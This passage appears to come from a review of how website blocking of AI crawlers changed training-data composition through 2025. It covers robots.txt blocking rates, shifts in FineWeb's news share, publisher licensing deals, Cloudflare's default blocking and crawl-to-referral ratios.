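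No later study seems to have repeated the token count, but other measurements suggest the forecasts were right about the direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites in August and September 2025. Of these, 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, as did about 25% of the top thousand. These percentages look close to the forecasts, but they are shares of websites rather than tokens, and a large site can supply thousands of times as many tokens as a small one.

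The closest test measured in tokens uses FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages from Common Crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of its tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 blocked Common Crawl from those same pages. In April 2024, the figure for C4's largest domains was 13.3%. The corpora differ, so the comparison supports a continued rise but doesn't show how large it was. There seems to be no comparable measurement for terms of service.

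Reputable news sites kept adding AI crawlers to their robots.txt files between September 2023 and May 2025, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that the share of top news sites blocking AI crawlers was still below 60%, compared with less than 10% of top retailers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 4% of those rated low.

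Longpre and his co-authors had warned that restrictions would skew training data away from news and recent material. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, and found that the share of tokens from highly factual news outlets had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%. But the share of text that scored well for educational quality had risen from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Blocking may not be the main cause of either change, because the web also changed over those years.

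Robots.txt was still the usual way to state a preference in 2025, and fewer than 0.2% of the sites used the "noai" tag. Some publishers had also begun to use robots.txt to reflect business deals. The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several others had licensing agreements with OpenAI and let in its crawlers while blocking those of other companies.

Website owners also gained a way to keep AI crawlers out instead of only asking them to stay away. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries over 16% of global internet traffic, began to block AI crawlers by default, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). From then until January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers. The reason is partly economic, because AI companies send websites few readers for the pages they crawl. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler visited about 14 pages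 for every reader Google sent to a website, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic.
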